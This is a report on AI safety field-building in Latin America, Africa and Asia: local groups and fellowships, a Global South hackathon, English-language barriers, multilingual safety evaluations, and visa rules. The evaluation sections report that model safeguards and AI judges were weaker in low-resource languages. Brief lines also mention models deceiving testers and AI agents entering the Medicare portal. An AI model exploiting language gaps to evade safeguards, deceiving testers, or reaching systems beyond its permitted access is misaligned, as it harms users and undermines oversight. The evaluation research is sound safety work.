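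In November 2024 Condor took its method to South Africa and held a camp for 24 students. Eight later applied for entry-level programmes in the field; all passed the first screening, and two went further. Six worked on building local groups, and the organisers credit the camp with the first university AI safety groups at Witwatersrand and Stellenbosch. Two more worked on evaluations for the British institute through the Cape Town group.

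Before the camp, 15 participants thought a lack of knowledge was keeping them out of the field, and afterwards eight did. The number who named money as an obstacle rose from five to ten. The camp seems to have taught participants about the subject and made them more aware of how little paid work there was.

Condor had closed by June 2026. The reason is unclear, though Open Philanthropy had given it about $954,000, with $301,197 in 2023 and the rest in 2024. One member of its small team left before the South African camp to pursue other projects, and local partners took over more of the organising.

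Condor had also helped students in Rio found impactRIO in July 2023. In *1 year update on impactRIO*, the group's director calls it the first AI safety group in Brazil, and could name only about five Brazilian researchers who worked on the subject. In its first year, 26 people completed at least one of its courses. Five members got places at Condor Camp and three at ML4Good.

The university then objected to the group's existence and stopped supporting it, at least temporarily, so impactRIO carried on as an unofficial club. The students had thought they had the right permissions and learned too late that one part of the university had not told another. A group in São Paulo that started at the same time already seemed inactive.

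### Two months in Mexico City

The AI Futures Fellowship placed researchers at the Instituto Tecnológico Autónomo de México (ITAM), a private university in Mexico City, for eight weeks in January and February 2024. Fellows worked with mentors on catastrophic and existential risks from advanced AI. The organisers rented an office in the La Condesa district and offered spare desks to visitors from abroad, according to the fellowship's *Visit Mexico City in January and February*.

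This was a good way to bring a research community to Mexico for a season, but the office was open for only two months, and most visitors had jobs or institutions elsewhere to return to. The fellowship has also closed, again for unclear reasons. Without a local organisation operating between seasons, its organisers would have had to raise money and find fellows again each year.

Mexican volunteers have since started AI Safety México, a smaller effort that has no paid staff and works with universities in Mérida and Guadalajara. Its organisers first mapped the AI safety work Mexicans were already doing and found that most of it was in security and governance.

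### The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub

Eitan Sprejer and Luca De Leo co-founded the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub (BAISH) in 2024, and it has become the largest AI safety community in Latin America. Its WhatsApp group has over 250 members. Between 50 and 80 people come to its monthly events, about half of them for the first time. More than 80 people have taken its courses, and members meet weekly to replicate experiments from recent safety papers.

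BAISH's fellowship, AISAR, gives people in Argentina a stipend and a mentor for a technical project. It had six scholars in the second half of 2025 and has 15 in its second round. BAISH also says it was instrumental in placing at least five members in full-time AI safety roles, at employers such as Equistamp, 80,000 Hours and Apart Research. The five include its own directors, who would probably have looked for such jobs anyway, and BAISH's help could have been anything from a reference to an encouraging conversation.

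BAISH also counts 20 members who got into outside programmes. Its list names at least 25 placements, so some members must have joined more than one. Eight placements were at ML4Good's short camps, and another eight were in MARS and SPAR, longer programmes in which newcomers do research with a mentor. These are good results for a group that relied on volunteers, though they depended heavily on programmes that other people run.

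BAISH members have published work on AI debate, in which two systems argue so that a person can judge which is right, and on whether a model's written reasoning accurately reflects how it reached an answer. Much of this work came out of weekend hackathons, and Argentina has no laboratory where the researchers could continue it. BAISH's directors want to start a governance think tank, which would give some of their members a local employer, but they first need funding for salaries.

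### A Spanish-language observatory and a regional network

The Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG) began in February 2023 to help Spanish-speaking countries prepare for global catastrophes. It is based in Spain but also works on Latin America. In its first nine months it contributed a chapter on extreme food shortages to a working manual for Argentina's 2024–2030 disaster plan. In 2024 it published a new edition of its report on Latin America and global catastrophic risks, with a foreword by Ernesto Zedillo, a former president of Mexico.

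ORCG's AI work has been mostly about Europe. It took part in drafting the EU's Code of Practice and wrote a report on using European supercomputers for AI research, though it also reviewed the progress of AI regulation in Latin America. At the end of 2024, it had funding for its AI projects through 2025 but not enough for its other work, including on pandemics and food. Funders were more willing to pay for advice to the EU, where there was a law to influence, than for advice to Latin American governments.

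LANAIS, the Latin American Network for AI Safety, held an online launch on 28 June 2025. Its founders thought groups in the region were isolated from one another and short of money. They promised a public map of organisations and researchers, career guides suited to local conditions, and help for people starting new groups. There is little sign yet of what came of these plans. ENAIS, the equivalent network in Europe, had similar aims and struggled to meet them without its own funding.

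### The Global South hackathon

Apart Research, an organisation that runs research competitions, held a Global South AI Safety Hackathon from 19 to 21 June 2026. Teams had 48 hours to write a report of four to eight pages, and 216 teams submitted one. Local organisers ran 17 in-person hubs in Latin America, Africa and the Asia-Pacific region, but none in Nigeria or Kenya.

| Where the team worked | Hubs | Projects | Projects in the top fifth |
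|---|---|---|---|
| Latin America | 7 | 45 | 14 |
| Asia-Pacific | 5 | 52 | 10 |
| Africa | 5 | 32 | 6 |
| Not at a hub | – | 87 | about 13 |

About 23% of hub projects reached the top fifth, compared with about 15% of the others. Working in person with mentors may have helped, but hubs could also choose their participants. Local organisers also recruited many of the judges, so scores from different cities may not be strictly comparable.

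In Mexico, 65 of the 106 people who registered turned up, and their teams submitted 19 projects. None of the participants had published research on AI safety. On the first day, the mentors discovered that many participants expected to build a product and had to steer them towards research questions. One team continued its project in Apart's fellowship.

The Bogotá hub did best, winning two of the six main prizes and two of the seven honourable mentions. Apart had reserved three of the main prizes for Latin America, so for those the hub's teams competed only with others from the region. Its winning entries were a dataset of attacks by Colombian armed groups using modified commercial drones and a study of which steps in a model's reasoning introduce social bias.

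#### What the Bogotá survey can show

After the event, 14 of the 16 people from the Bogotá hub who answered Apart's survey said they were now trying to move into AI safety work. One more already worked in it. The 16 were the last in a long process of selection:

- 179 people applied, and the organiser accepted about 60, favouring those who had already engaged with the subject and could describe a project;
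- 33 came on the Friday;
- 25 took part in a submitted report;
- 16 answered this survey.

Slightly under half of those who came responded. If none of the others were trying to enter the field, the share would be 42% instead of 88%. The true share is probably between the two, since people who left early or were disappointed had less reason to fill in a form.

Nobody seems to have asked participants beforehand whether they were already trying to enter the field. Some surely were, given how the organiser chose them, so the survey cannot show how many changed their minds that weekend. It does show that people who had mostly never done safety research still liked the idea of entering the field after two sleepless nights of it, which is useful to know before funding a longer course.

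Stated intentions also fade with time. Among Condor's alumni, about eight had shifted towards a safety career for every one who held a position. At that ratio, one or two of the 14 in Bogotá would have jobs within a year. This estimate is rough because a weekend differs from a residential camp, but it is a better guide than 14 out of 16.

The hub's organiser, a political scientist with a full-time job elsewhere, prepared the event in six weeks without pay. He concluded that the hub was held back by his lack of time to keep people working afterwards, not by a lack of talent or money. The hub cost only about $104 per person.

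### Why some programmes lasted

| Programme | Who ran it | University's role | Latest known state |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILINA | Small team with foreign grants | No formal host | Recruiting fellows in 2026 |
| AISSA | Small team with foreign grants | Partner in the fellowship | First fellowship finished in April 2026 |
| BAISH | Mostly volunteers | Draws on students at the University of Buenos Aires | Fellowship growing in 2026 |
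| Condor Camp | Team with large foreign grants | Source of students | Closed |
| AI Futures Fellowship | Staff for one season | Host | Closed |
| impactRIO | Students | Withdrew its support | Unofficial club in 2024 |

Having paid staff does not explain which programmes survived. Condor closed, although its two main grants were nearly 16 times the total of the four grants that BAISH lists. BAISH, whose fellowship has also had other money, grew with 16 volunteers. Pay probably matters more for growth than for survival, because volunteers in both Buenos Aires and Bogotá say they have reached the limit of what they can do in their spare time.

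A university's support helps only if somebody there wants the work to continue. ITAM hosted a fellowship that ended, and impactRIO's university turned against it. In Cape Town, the head of the university's AI initiative has his own research and students in AI safety, which gives him a reason to keep working with AISSA.

Almost all of these groups lack local employers, so that cannot explain why one closed and another did not. No Latin American government runs an AI safety institute. Two Brazilian think tanks have proposed one, but the proposed institute has no mandate or budget. No university in the region has a laboratory devoted to technical safety, though researchers at the Federal University of Goiás have built a test of whether models protect some minority groups from hate speech better than others. The shortage of local employers does explain why BAISH's best-known placements are with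 foreign organisations. Cape Town is slightly better off, with contract work from Britain and 20 planned student places.

Departures may have mattered at Condor, though the South African camp went ahead after a departure. ILINA's programme in Nairobi has continued while its founder is a doctoral student at Cambridge, so a programme can have a leader abroad if others can run it. A group that depends on one unpaid person, as the Bogotá hub did, is at much greater risk.

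The clearest difference between the closed programmes and the survivors is that the survivors stayed active between events. Condor and the Mexico City fellowship gathered people for a limited time and then sent them home. BAISH holds events every month, and AISSA had courses and research contracts before it had a fellowship. With regular activity, members can replace organisers who leave, and organisers learn quickly when interest falls.

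Even that explanation rests on a few cases, and the surviving programmes are young. In 2024, when Condor was about two years old, it had run three camps, received a large new grant and planned to expand to another continent. BAISH was also about two years old in 2026.

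## English, translation and differing ideas of safety

The Buenos Aires hub runs its introductory course in person in a Spanish-speaking city, but it expects applicants to have "a good level of English", probably because of the course material. According to BAISH's *AI Safety Fundamentals*, participants spend two to three hours a week on a BlueDot Impact course, then meet on Friday afternoons to discuss it. Language also limits the field because the word "safety" has no exact equivalent in several major languages. In addition, many people in poorer countries think the field focuses on the wrong dangers.

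### The cost of working in English

The best measurements of how working in English burdens non-native speakers come from other sciences. Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues (2023), in *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science*, surveyed 908 environmental scientists of eight nationalities, all of whom had published at least one paper in English as first author. The table compares non-native speakers with native speakers. The figures are for people who had published only one English paper, except those for talks, where the extra time did not shrink with experience.

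| | Moderate English (Bolivians, Spaniards, Ukrainians) | Low English (Bangladeshis, Japanese, Nepalis) | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra time to read a paper | 47% | 91% | – |
| Extra time to write a paper | 51% | 30% | – |
| Extra time to prepare a talk | 94% | 38% | – |
| Have had a paper rejected over its English | 38% | 36% | 14% |
| Journals often or always ask for better English | 43% | 43% | 3% |

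The non-native speakers estimated that, in their own language, they would need less time than native speakers to read or write the same paper, so they were not simply slower workers. It is less clear why the group with weaker English spent less extra time on writing and talks. Part of the reason may be that Japanese researchers often pay professional editors.

Slower reading in English can add up to 19 working days a year for a doctoral student. About 30% of early-career Japanese and Spanish researchers often or always skipped English-language conferences because of the language, and about half avoided giving talks. People in AI safety often find a first job through someone they have met, so missing these chances may hurt them more than a journal's complaints about their grammar.

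These figures rest on people's own estimates, and the survey left out anyone who had given up on publishing in English. *Disadvantages in preparing and publishing scientific papers* similarly found that 43.5% of the Colombian biologists it surveyed reported rejections or revisions because of their English grammar or style. The study did not include native speakers for comparison.

The Buenos Aires course has nine discussion sessions, which require about 22 hours of preparation. If Argentine participants read English as slowly as the Bolivians, Spaniards and Ukrainians in the survey, they would need about ten more hours. A motivated student could manage that, but it would come on top of a job or a degree.

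Chatbots have made it much easier to write in English since that survey. But they have also led ML4Good to interview its applicants, which gives fluent speakers the advantage again.

English may also help explain where groups have formed in Africa. The best-known ones are in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa, where English is an official language, rather than in French- or Portuguese-speaking countries.

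### Translation and its reach

Most local groups leave the reading in English and help people discuss it. Some send people elsewhere. AI Safety Tokyo, for example, directs those who would rather speak Japanese to ALIGN. CeSIA's work with French YouTubers has reached far more people than the courses have, but watching a video takes much less commitment than eight weeks of study, and few viewers will go on to work in the field.

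Governments testing AI models have done some of the most careful translation. For one joint exercise, state institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts from English. The Canadian team, which handled Cantonese, translated only part of the set. It found that machine translation kept slipping into Mandarin and needed heavy correction by a native speaker.

The Canadians also found that a translated question can lose its purpose. One prompt tested whether a model would help infringe the copyright on T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but the team was judging answers for Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where that copyright expired in 2016.

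### One word for safety and security

In English, safety usually means protection from accidents and unintended harm, and security means protection from deliberate attack. German *Sicherheit*, Spanish *seguridad* and Portuguese *segurança* cover both. French has two words, *sécurité* and *sûreté*, but their meanings vary by field. In French aviation, *sécurité* means preventing crashes and *sûreté* means stopping hijackers, while in the nuclear industry *sûreté* means preventing accidents.

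The confusion is clearest in names. CeSIA and the state network INESIA both have *sécurité* in their full French names, but CeSIA calls itself a center for AI *safety* in English, while Campus France announced INESIA in English as an institute to "assess and secure AIs". When the British institute replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name, it signalled more attention to crime and national security. A German newspaper could keep calling it the *KI-Sicherheitsinstitut*, and its readers might not notice the change.

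The German *Sicherheit* and the Spanish *seguridad* can each mean safety or security, but this problem is manageable in EU law. The AI Act has equal force in 24 languages, and its German version distinguishes a *Sicherheitsbauteil* (safety component) from *Cybersicherheit*. The Code of Practice needs more care because it calls for safety measures to stop a model from doing harm and separate security measures to stop thieves from stealing it. If a translator writes *medidas de seguridad* for both, Spanish readers have to work out which is meant. Other fields have solved this by adding an adjective. The International Atomic Energy Agency's Spanish texts use *seguridad tecnológica* for safety and *seguridad física* for security.

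The ambiguity probably does more harm in public debate, where people rarely define their terms. In Latin America, *seguridad* and *segurança* are also everyday words for protection from crime, and a Brazilian who hears *segurança da IA* may think first of police cameras or stolen data. The Spanish-speaking observatory ORCG avoids the problem by naming itself after "global catastrophic risks". The groups in Buenos Aires and Mexico keep "AI Safety" in English, which means little to people outside the field.

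### Do safeguards work in other languages?

Developers have tested their models' safeguards mostly in English, and the safeguards may be weaker in low-resource languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise for which the institutes translated those prompts. Teams from eight countries and the EU tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in English, Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The prompts concerned privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. The Singapore team ran the models, and speakers of each language judged the answers.

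On average, 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's were acceptable. The report does not identify which model got which score. Scores in other languages were generally lower than in English, but by no more than about 10–15%, and the gap also appeared in Mandarin and Japanese, which have plenty of training text. On privacy, English scored lower than several other languages. Each result came from a single run, and few people checked the answers in most languages.

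The teams also had a third AI model judge the answers, since developers increasingly rely on AI judges. It disagreed with the human judges on 18.9% of the Japanese answers and 15.0% of the Telugu ones. Often the answer opened with a warning but then gave the harmful content, and the AI judge accepted it.

A later exercise, described in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), tested two unnamed models as AI agents on tasks involving fraud or leaks of private information. The models behaved safely in about 46% and 23% of tasks. Their combined rate was slightly higher in English, at about 40%, but only the better model was safer in English.

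Those low scores reflect both unsafe behavior and incompetence. An agent also failed if it refused a harmless task or could not carry it out, and some failures occurred because translation changed a tool's name in the instructions but not in the software. AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, which is a problem because institutes have fewer speakers of such languages to check the judges' work.

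Independent researchers have studied more low-resource languages, on a smaller scale. Gaikwad (2026), in *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, put the same 75 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, in six languages. The model gave no unsafe answers in English and 35 out of 375 (9.3%) in Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. In a statistical test, the probability of so large a gap arising by chance was about 1 in 800. The test treats the 375 answers as independent, although they come from the same 75 requests, so the true probability is higher. Software did both the translating and the judging, and no Yoruba speaker checked the results.

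*LSR (2026)* reports a much wider gap, with models refusing about 90% of harmful requests in English but only 35–55% in four West African languages. A model that doesn't refuse may still give no real help, though, since it may misunderstand a question in Hausa and answer with something useless. Native speakers can tell whether an answer would help, and in *SomaliBench Eval (2026)*, which compares refusals in English and Somali, a native speaker checked a sample of the automated judgements.

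#### The newest models

Mistral Large, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 all date from 2024. For newer models, much of the public evidence comes from the developers. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic ran its shortened safety tests of Claude Opus 4.1 in English only, according to the *Claude 4.1 System Card*. A year later it was testing in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian. Across the seven languages combined, Claude Fable 5.1 gave harmless answers to 94.67% of harmful requests when it ran without extra instructions, and to 99.53% in the company's own chat service, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). *Section 8*, a third party's summary of the card for an earlier model, Mythos Preview, reports minimal differences among these languages.

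One leading developer may have nearly closed the gap in major languages, at least on its own tests. None of the seven languages comes from sub-Saharan Africa, but the same card reports that Fable 5.1 averaged 94.0% on a knowledge test in 42 languages, including Yoruba, Igbo and Chichewa. Anthropic has published evidence that the model is useful in such languages, but not that its safeguards hold in them. As a model becomes more fluent in a language such as Yoruba, any harmful answers it gives in that language are less likely to be gibberish.

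Translated English tests would still miss some faults. Gaikwad compares these tests to pulse oximeters, the finger clips that measure blood oxygen. Manufacturers calibrated them mostly on light-skinned people, and they missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. Similarly, a list of harms drawn up by English-speaking teams will omit some that only people elsewhere would recognise. Gaikwad cites UbuntuGuard, a test built from questions by 155 African experts, whose results showed that English-centred tests overstate how safe models are in other languages.

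### Whose dangers come first

Some people with good English and a clear idea of what "safety" means still reject the field's priorities. African civil society writers argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that people already suffer, such as disinformation and unfair automated decisions, and from jobs and who controls the technology. A ministry with a handful of AI specialists cannot follow every debate, so a summit about rogue systems takes time that might have gone to labour law or data centres. Ownership matters because foreign companies supply most of the models, and the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane has called the spread of such systems "algorithmic colonization". Indian officials made a milder version of this case when they built their summit around development.

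The usual reply is that both agendas need people who can test AI, access to the systems, and somewhere to report failures, whether a government wants to know if a welfare system is biased or fears that a model could help with weapons. Global Network Initiative's *MAP-AI at the India AI Impact Summit, 2026* describes rights groups acting on this view. With the Centre for Communication Governance in Delhi, they ran a programme that covered safety frameworks and testing capacity as well as human rights, and paid for about four dozen academics and campaigners from the Global South to attend.

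That rebuts the claim that the two causes are opposed, but it doesn't settle which to fund first. Studying how models deceive their testers does little for someone who has lost a job to software, and bias audits would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from entering the Medicare portal.

Some Nigerian organisers take a third position. They accept that catastrophic risk is important but object that Africa, with 1.4 billion people, is largely missing from the discussion. They think African safety work already exists but goes unnoticed, and that its researchers belong in the same conversations as Anthropic's safety teams and GovAI's fellows. AI Safety Hub Nigeria's work preparing people for MATS fits this view. The first group of critics would point out that Nigerians could join those conversations in large numbers and still have no say over what the field studies.

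*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) offers evidence for that worry. It examines who decided what to test, and who controlled the computers, money and access to models, in twelve evaluation projects concerning Africa. Africans often supplied data, languages and test questions while outsiders kept control of the rest. When Africans designed a test but did not control the resources behind it, they never achieved more than partial independence.

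The division of labour was the same for Kenya, the only African member of the institutes' network. In the first multilingual exercise, Kenyans checked and judged answers in Kiswahili. In the agent exercise they also wrote ten fraud tasks and the tools for them, and they are listed as co-authors of the report. Singapore and Britain led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running a model, though Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show whether it could have. Most of the other members are rich countries, and several of them also left the main runs to Singapore, so convenience may explain the arrangement as much as power does.

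Independent testing would still cost Kenya more than it costs Singapore. Developers usually charge by the amount of text a model processes, which tends to make low-resource languages more expensive, and they set prices in dollars. Gaikwad, who works independently in Bengaluru, ran the whole Llama test in two hours on a laptop, which was possible only because Meta lets anyone download the model. A researcher who wants to test a closed model in Yoruba must pay for every answer, and the company can withdraw access if it objects to the questions.

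## Moving to a hub or staying home: visas, relocation and remote work

Suppose a machine-learning researcher in Nairobi finishes a fellowship and gets job offers from an AI company in San Francisco and a research group in London. The researcher could probably start work in London within a few months. The San Francisco company must first enter a visa lottery, and in late 2026 it cannot tell whether the visa will cost it a few thousand dollars or more than $100,000 if it wins.

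### Work visas for the United States

Most American employers who want to hire a skilled foreigner apply for an H-1B visa. Companies compete for roughly 85,000 visas a year by registering candidates in March, at $215 each. After the 2026 draw, employers could file full petitions from 1 April, and new staff could start work on 1 October at the earliest, according to the National Law Review. Someone offered a job in April 2026, just after the draw, therefore cannot start until at least October 2027, 18 months later.

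The 2026 lottery was the first to favour salaries that are high for their occupation and area. Adams and Reese's *Analyzing the FY 2027 Lottery Data* (2026) explains that a candidate in the top wage band got four entries and one in the bottom band got one. According to Manifest Law, the government projected a 15.3% chance of selection in the bottom band and 61.2% in the top. At those odds, someone who entered two years running would have about a 28% chance of selection in the bottom band and 85% in the top.

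The odds in the H-1B lottery were probably better than that, because registrations fell from 343,981 to 211,600. But 71.5% of the people selected held American advanced degrees, up from 57% the year before, according to Wolfsdorf's *H-1B Cap Reached*. A researcher with a doctorate from Prague or Bengaluru is therefore competing for a smaller share of the places.

Universities and non-profit research organisations are exempt from the annual limit, so they can apply at any time without entering the lottery. This helps a centre at Berkeley and probably some independent safety groups, which could rarely offer salaries high enough to succeed in the lottery.

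### The $100,000 charge

On 19 September 2025 President Trump signed a proclamation, *Restriction on Entry of Certain Nonimmigrant Workers* (Federal Register, 2025), that required employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B worker they brought from abroad. The ordinary fees were $2,000 to $5,000. People already in the country who were changing from a student visa were exempt. A large AI company could afford the charge for someone it badly wanted, but a small non-profit could fund almost five fellows in Cape Town with the same money.

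A federal court in Massachusetts struck down the charge in June 2026, and an appeals court refused to suspend that ruling. Trump still extended the charge for another year on 18 September. On 30 September a court in California also blocked the charge, including the extension. Immigration officials then began approving some petitions without the payment, according to Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump's $100,000 fee*, though others stayed pending even after employers had paid extra for a decision within 15 working days. The government has appealed both rulings and says it will collect the money if it wins, according to Business Today's *H 1B $100,000 fee update US approves petitions without payment*.

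Uncertainty over the $100,000 H-1B fee deters employers even while the courts are blocking it. Davies and Mochernak (2026) report in *California schools back off from hiring foreign teachers over visa fee uncertainty* that the Long Beach school district will not recruit abroad until the matter is settled. A single bill of this size could upset the budget of a school district or a safety non-profit. The White House claimed that the fee had cut requests for H-1B workers from abroad by nearly 97%, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle*. That figure covers every occupation, and some employers probably hired people who were already in the country instead.

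They may soon lose that option, because in August 2026 the government proposed a separate fee of about $103,000 that would also apply to first-time applicants inside the United States, including foreign students taking their first job. The fee could take effect as early as March 2027, in time for the next lottery.

Some researchers can avoid the H-1B. The O-1 visa, for people of "extraordinary ability", has no lottery, but a newcomer with one workshop paper would find it hard to qualify. The L-1 lets an organisation transfer someone who has worked for it abroad for at least a year, so joining an office in London or Singapore can be a way into the Bay Area. Australians can use the E-3, and Canadians and Mexicans can use the TN, but Kenyans, for example, have no equivalent.

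### Arriving as a student

A researcher who goes to the United States for a doctorate can build local contacts for years before looking for work there. But student visa refusals reached a ten-year high in 2025, and officials turned down 61% of Indian applicants, according to ICEF Monitor's *Visa rejections climb in the US for international students from key markets* (2026). Refusal rates were also rising in Ghana, Nepal and Pakistan, where American universities had been recruiting more students.

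In 2026 the US government tried to tighten the rules for students already in the country. One measure would have required them to apply for an extension to stay longer than four years. American doctorates often take longer than that, so many students would have had to apply partway through their research. A judge threw out the rule on 16 November, according to National Law Review's *Court Vacates DHS Rule Setting Fixed Admission Periods*.

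The next day another judge suspended guidance that had limited internships during a degree to those required of every student on the course. Jackson Lewis' *F-1 Student Visa Rules* (2026) notes that elective internships for credit had qualified since 1991. The restriction matters in AI safety because students often meet future employers through summer internships at companies or testing organisations, which degrees rarely require.

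### London and Brussels

Britain's skilled worker visa has no lottery and no annual limit. The employer needs a sponsor's licence, and since July 2025 the job has normally had to pay at least £41,700 a year, which most technical safety jobs in London do. The worker also pays a health surcharge in advance for the whole visa. The surcharge was set at £1,035 a year in 2024, so three years would cost £3,105 on top of the application fee. Applicants abroad usually get a decision within about three weeks.

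A sponsored worker who loses their job normally has 60 days to find another sponsor or leave, which is a serious risk at a non-profit funded by one-year grants. The Global Talent visa avoids this risk. It requires endorsement from a body such as the Royal Society instead of a job offer, and holders can change employers or start an organisation. As with the O-1, researchers who have published good work are most likely to get it.

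The Commission's citizenship rule bars our Nairobi researcher from working at the AI Office in Brussels unless they become an EU citizen. Germany normally requires five years' residence for citizenship, so someone who began a doctorate in Tübingen in 2026 might be able to apply to the Office in the early 2030s.

### Short visits

Travelling to a conference or camp abroad can be harder than getting a place at it. The table combines US visa refusal rates for the year to September 2025, from the State Department's *Adjusted Refusal Rate*, with figures for the Schengen area, the 29 European countries that share a short-stay visa.

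| Country | US visitor visas refused | Schengen applications that failed, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Senegal | 74.0% | over 51% |
| Kenya | 68.2% | not given |
| Ghana | 64.3% | 46.5% |
| Nigeria | 57.0% | about 48% |
| Colombia | 32.8% | no visa needed |
| India | 22.0% | 15.8% |
| China | 20.2% | just over 4% |
| Brazil | 14.9% | no visa needed |
| South Africa | 11.7% | about 6% |
| Argentina | 7.5% | no visa needed |

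The European figures come from VisasNews, except the Indian one, which comes from Business Today (2026), and the South African one, which is calculated from the totals in Travel News' *SA Schengen visa demand rises*. The European figures group applications by the country where people applied, while the American ones go by the applicant's nationality.

American refusal rates have risen from a year earlier, when the State Department refused 63.3% of Kenyan applicants, 55.6% of Ghanaians and 16.3% of Indians. The Schengen countries refused 14.8% of applications overall in 2024, down from 17.9% in 2022, but their refusal rate in Nigeria rose from 40.8% in 2023 to 45.9% in 2024, according to the European Commission (2025).

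These rates cover tourists and visiting relatives as well as researchers, and a letter from a respected university may help. But American officials must assume that a visitor intends to stay unless the applicant shows strong ties to home. A 24-year-old with no property or permanent job, like many fellowship applicants, has few such ties to show. If ten Nigerians invited to a workshop in Berkeley did no better than average, five or six would be refused. That estimate is optimistic for 2026, because in December 2025 Trump suspended visitor, student and exchange visas for Nigerians, Senegalese and several other nationalities, with some exceptions.

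Latin Americans can attend European events far more easily, so a student from Bogotá or Buenos Aires needs only an invitation and the fare to go to a camp in France. Most Indians and Africans attending the 2027 summit in Geneva will need Schengen visas, since Switzerland is in the Schengen area. Refusal rates also vary by host country. Slovenia refused 46.1% of Indian applications in 2025, about three times the rate for the area as a whole. European organisers could check these rates before booking a venue, though the rates partly reflect who applies to each country.

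Paid fellowships are harder because a visitor visa generally doesn't allow paid work. A three-month placement in the United States often requires an exchange visa, and an approved organisation must sponsor the fellow.

### Who leaves, and where they go

The best migration data cover AI researchers in general. The think tank MacroPolo traced the careers of people with papers at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. In 2022, 18% of them had taken their first degree in the United States, but 42% worked there. Nearly all the Indian-educated researchers in MacroPolo's first study, in 2019, had left India, while about a fifth of those in the 2022 study had stayed. India may be getting better at keeping its researchers, though NeurIPS authors are a small elite among Indian engineers.

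Siddhi Pal of interface told Transformer that the Europeans the AI Office struggles to recruit often leave for higher pay in the United States. Those who stay tend to choose London, Paris, Cambridge, Amsterdam or Barcelona. Organizations in Tübingen or Prague could recruit from the same group.

Nobody seems to have published a count of where alumni of MATS and similar fellowships live. Programmes usually name their alumni's employers, but someone employed by a London organisation may still live in Buenos Aires. AI Safety Camp alumni have founded organisations in Prague and Amsterdam as well as London, and a GovAI fellowship can be a short stay or the start of a move.

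The Center on Long-Term Risk moved as an organisation. Members of the Swiss effective altruism movement founded it in 2013 as the Foundational Research Institute, to study how to prevent suffering on a vast scale, including suffering that might result from conflict between advanced AI systems. Its parent foundation moved from Basel to Berlin. Around the start of 2020 the team moved again, to London, where it expected to hire and keep staff more easily and work with more researchers. It took its present name in 2020.

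The group moved from Berlin to Britain shortly before the immigration rules changed. EU and Swiss citizens who settled in Britain before the end of 2020 could apply to stay permanently under the post-Brexit scheme, without a sponsor. Had the group moved a year later, it would have needed a visa for each of its German staff. Berlin lost one of its few employers in the field about four years before KIRA appeared in the lobby register.

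### Working remotely

A remote job lets a researcher stay near family, and the employer avoids a visa application and can often pay a lower salary. Employers without a legal entity in the researcher's country usually take the researcher on as a contractor or hire them through an intermediary firm. Contractors often have no paid leave or protection from dismissal, and must handle their own taxes.

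Time zones make remote work easier from some places than others. Cape Town is one or two hours ahead of London but nine or ten ahead of Berkeley. Buenos Aires is only four or five hours ahead of Berkeley, so a team there can spend most of its afternoon working alongside Californian colleagues. Someone in Bengaluru would have to join a morning meeting in California late in the evening.

People who run remote programmes often argue that talent is everywhere and that research needs only a laptop and a good connection. This is true for building benchmarks and studying openly available models. A Cape Town team completed four tasks for the British institute, which shows that a government will pay for remote work. The argument is weaker for testing unreleased models, which companies prefer to keep in a few secure places.

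Evidence from other sciences is less encouraging for remote work. Lin, Frey and Wu (Nature, 2023) compared on-site and remote teams across some 20 million papers and 4 million patents. They rated a work as more of a breakthrough if later authors cited it without the older work it built on, reasoning that a breakthrough makes its predecessors less necessary. Remote teams were consistently less likely to produce breakthroughs. Their members also collaborated more on technical tasks, such as running experiments, and less on conceiving the research.

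This is a correlation, and teams spread across several cities may differ from others in unmeasured ways. Much of the work also predates good video calls. Still, the finding is a concern for AI safety, which has few agreed methods and needs new ideas more than a mature science does.

The best-known experiment with favourable results for remote work tested a hybrid schedule. Bloom, Han and Liang randomly allowed some of 1,612 staff at the Chinese travel company Trip.com to work from home two days a week. Resignations fell by a third and performance reviews did not suffer. But they still spent three days a week in the office with colleagues they already knew, and a new hire in Lagos who has never met the team is in a very different position.

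Within AI safety, there is little evidence on remote versus in-person work beyond Apart's hackathon, where in-person hubs did better but could choose their members. A cautious employer might bring a remote recruit to the office for the first few weeks, when the team decides what to work on, though this would still require a visa.

### Programmes in easier places

Lower costs and easier visas were among the reasons for holding the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship in Cape Town. The difference in visa rules is large for some Africans. Since 2023, Kenyans have been able to visit South Africa without a visa for up to 90 days a year, although a paid placement may still require a permit. Nigerians, Indians and Chinese still need visas. Singapore's fellowship makes a similar offer in Asia.

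Such programmes give newcomers what they first need from a hub, a few months of working beside other people on the same subject, though they don't provide the job that comes next. The Cape Town organisers counted on growing demand for safety researchers at three South African universities, but a fellow from abroad will still need a work visa to take one of those posts.

### What emigrants give back

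Newer research suggests that the emigration of skilled people can benefit the country that trained them, though economists used to treat it as a plain loss. Gaurav Khanna and Nicolas Morales found that the prospect of an American H-1B job drew many Indians into computer science, and that those who stayed or came back helped India's software industry grow. Paolo Abarcar and Caroline Theoharides estimated that when the United States made more visas available to Filipino nurses, about nine more people qualified as nurses for each one who emigrated.

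The first half of this mechanism also operates in AI safety. Thousands of people apply for MATS and the Cape Town fellowship, and most study the subject before applying. But India had software companies to employ the people who didn't leave, whereas someone in Lagos who is rejected by MATS has almost no local safety employers to turn to.

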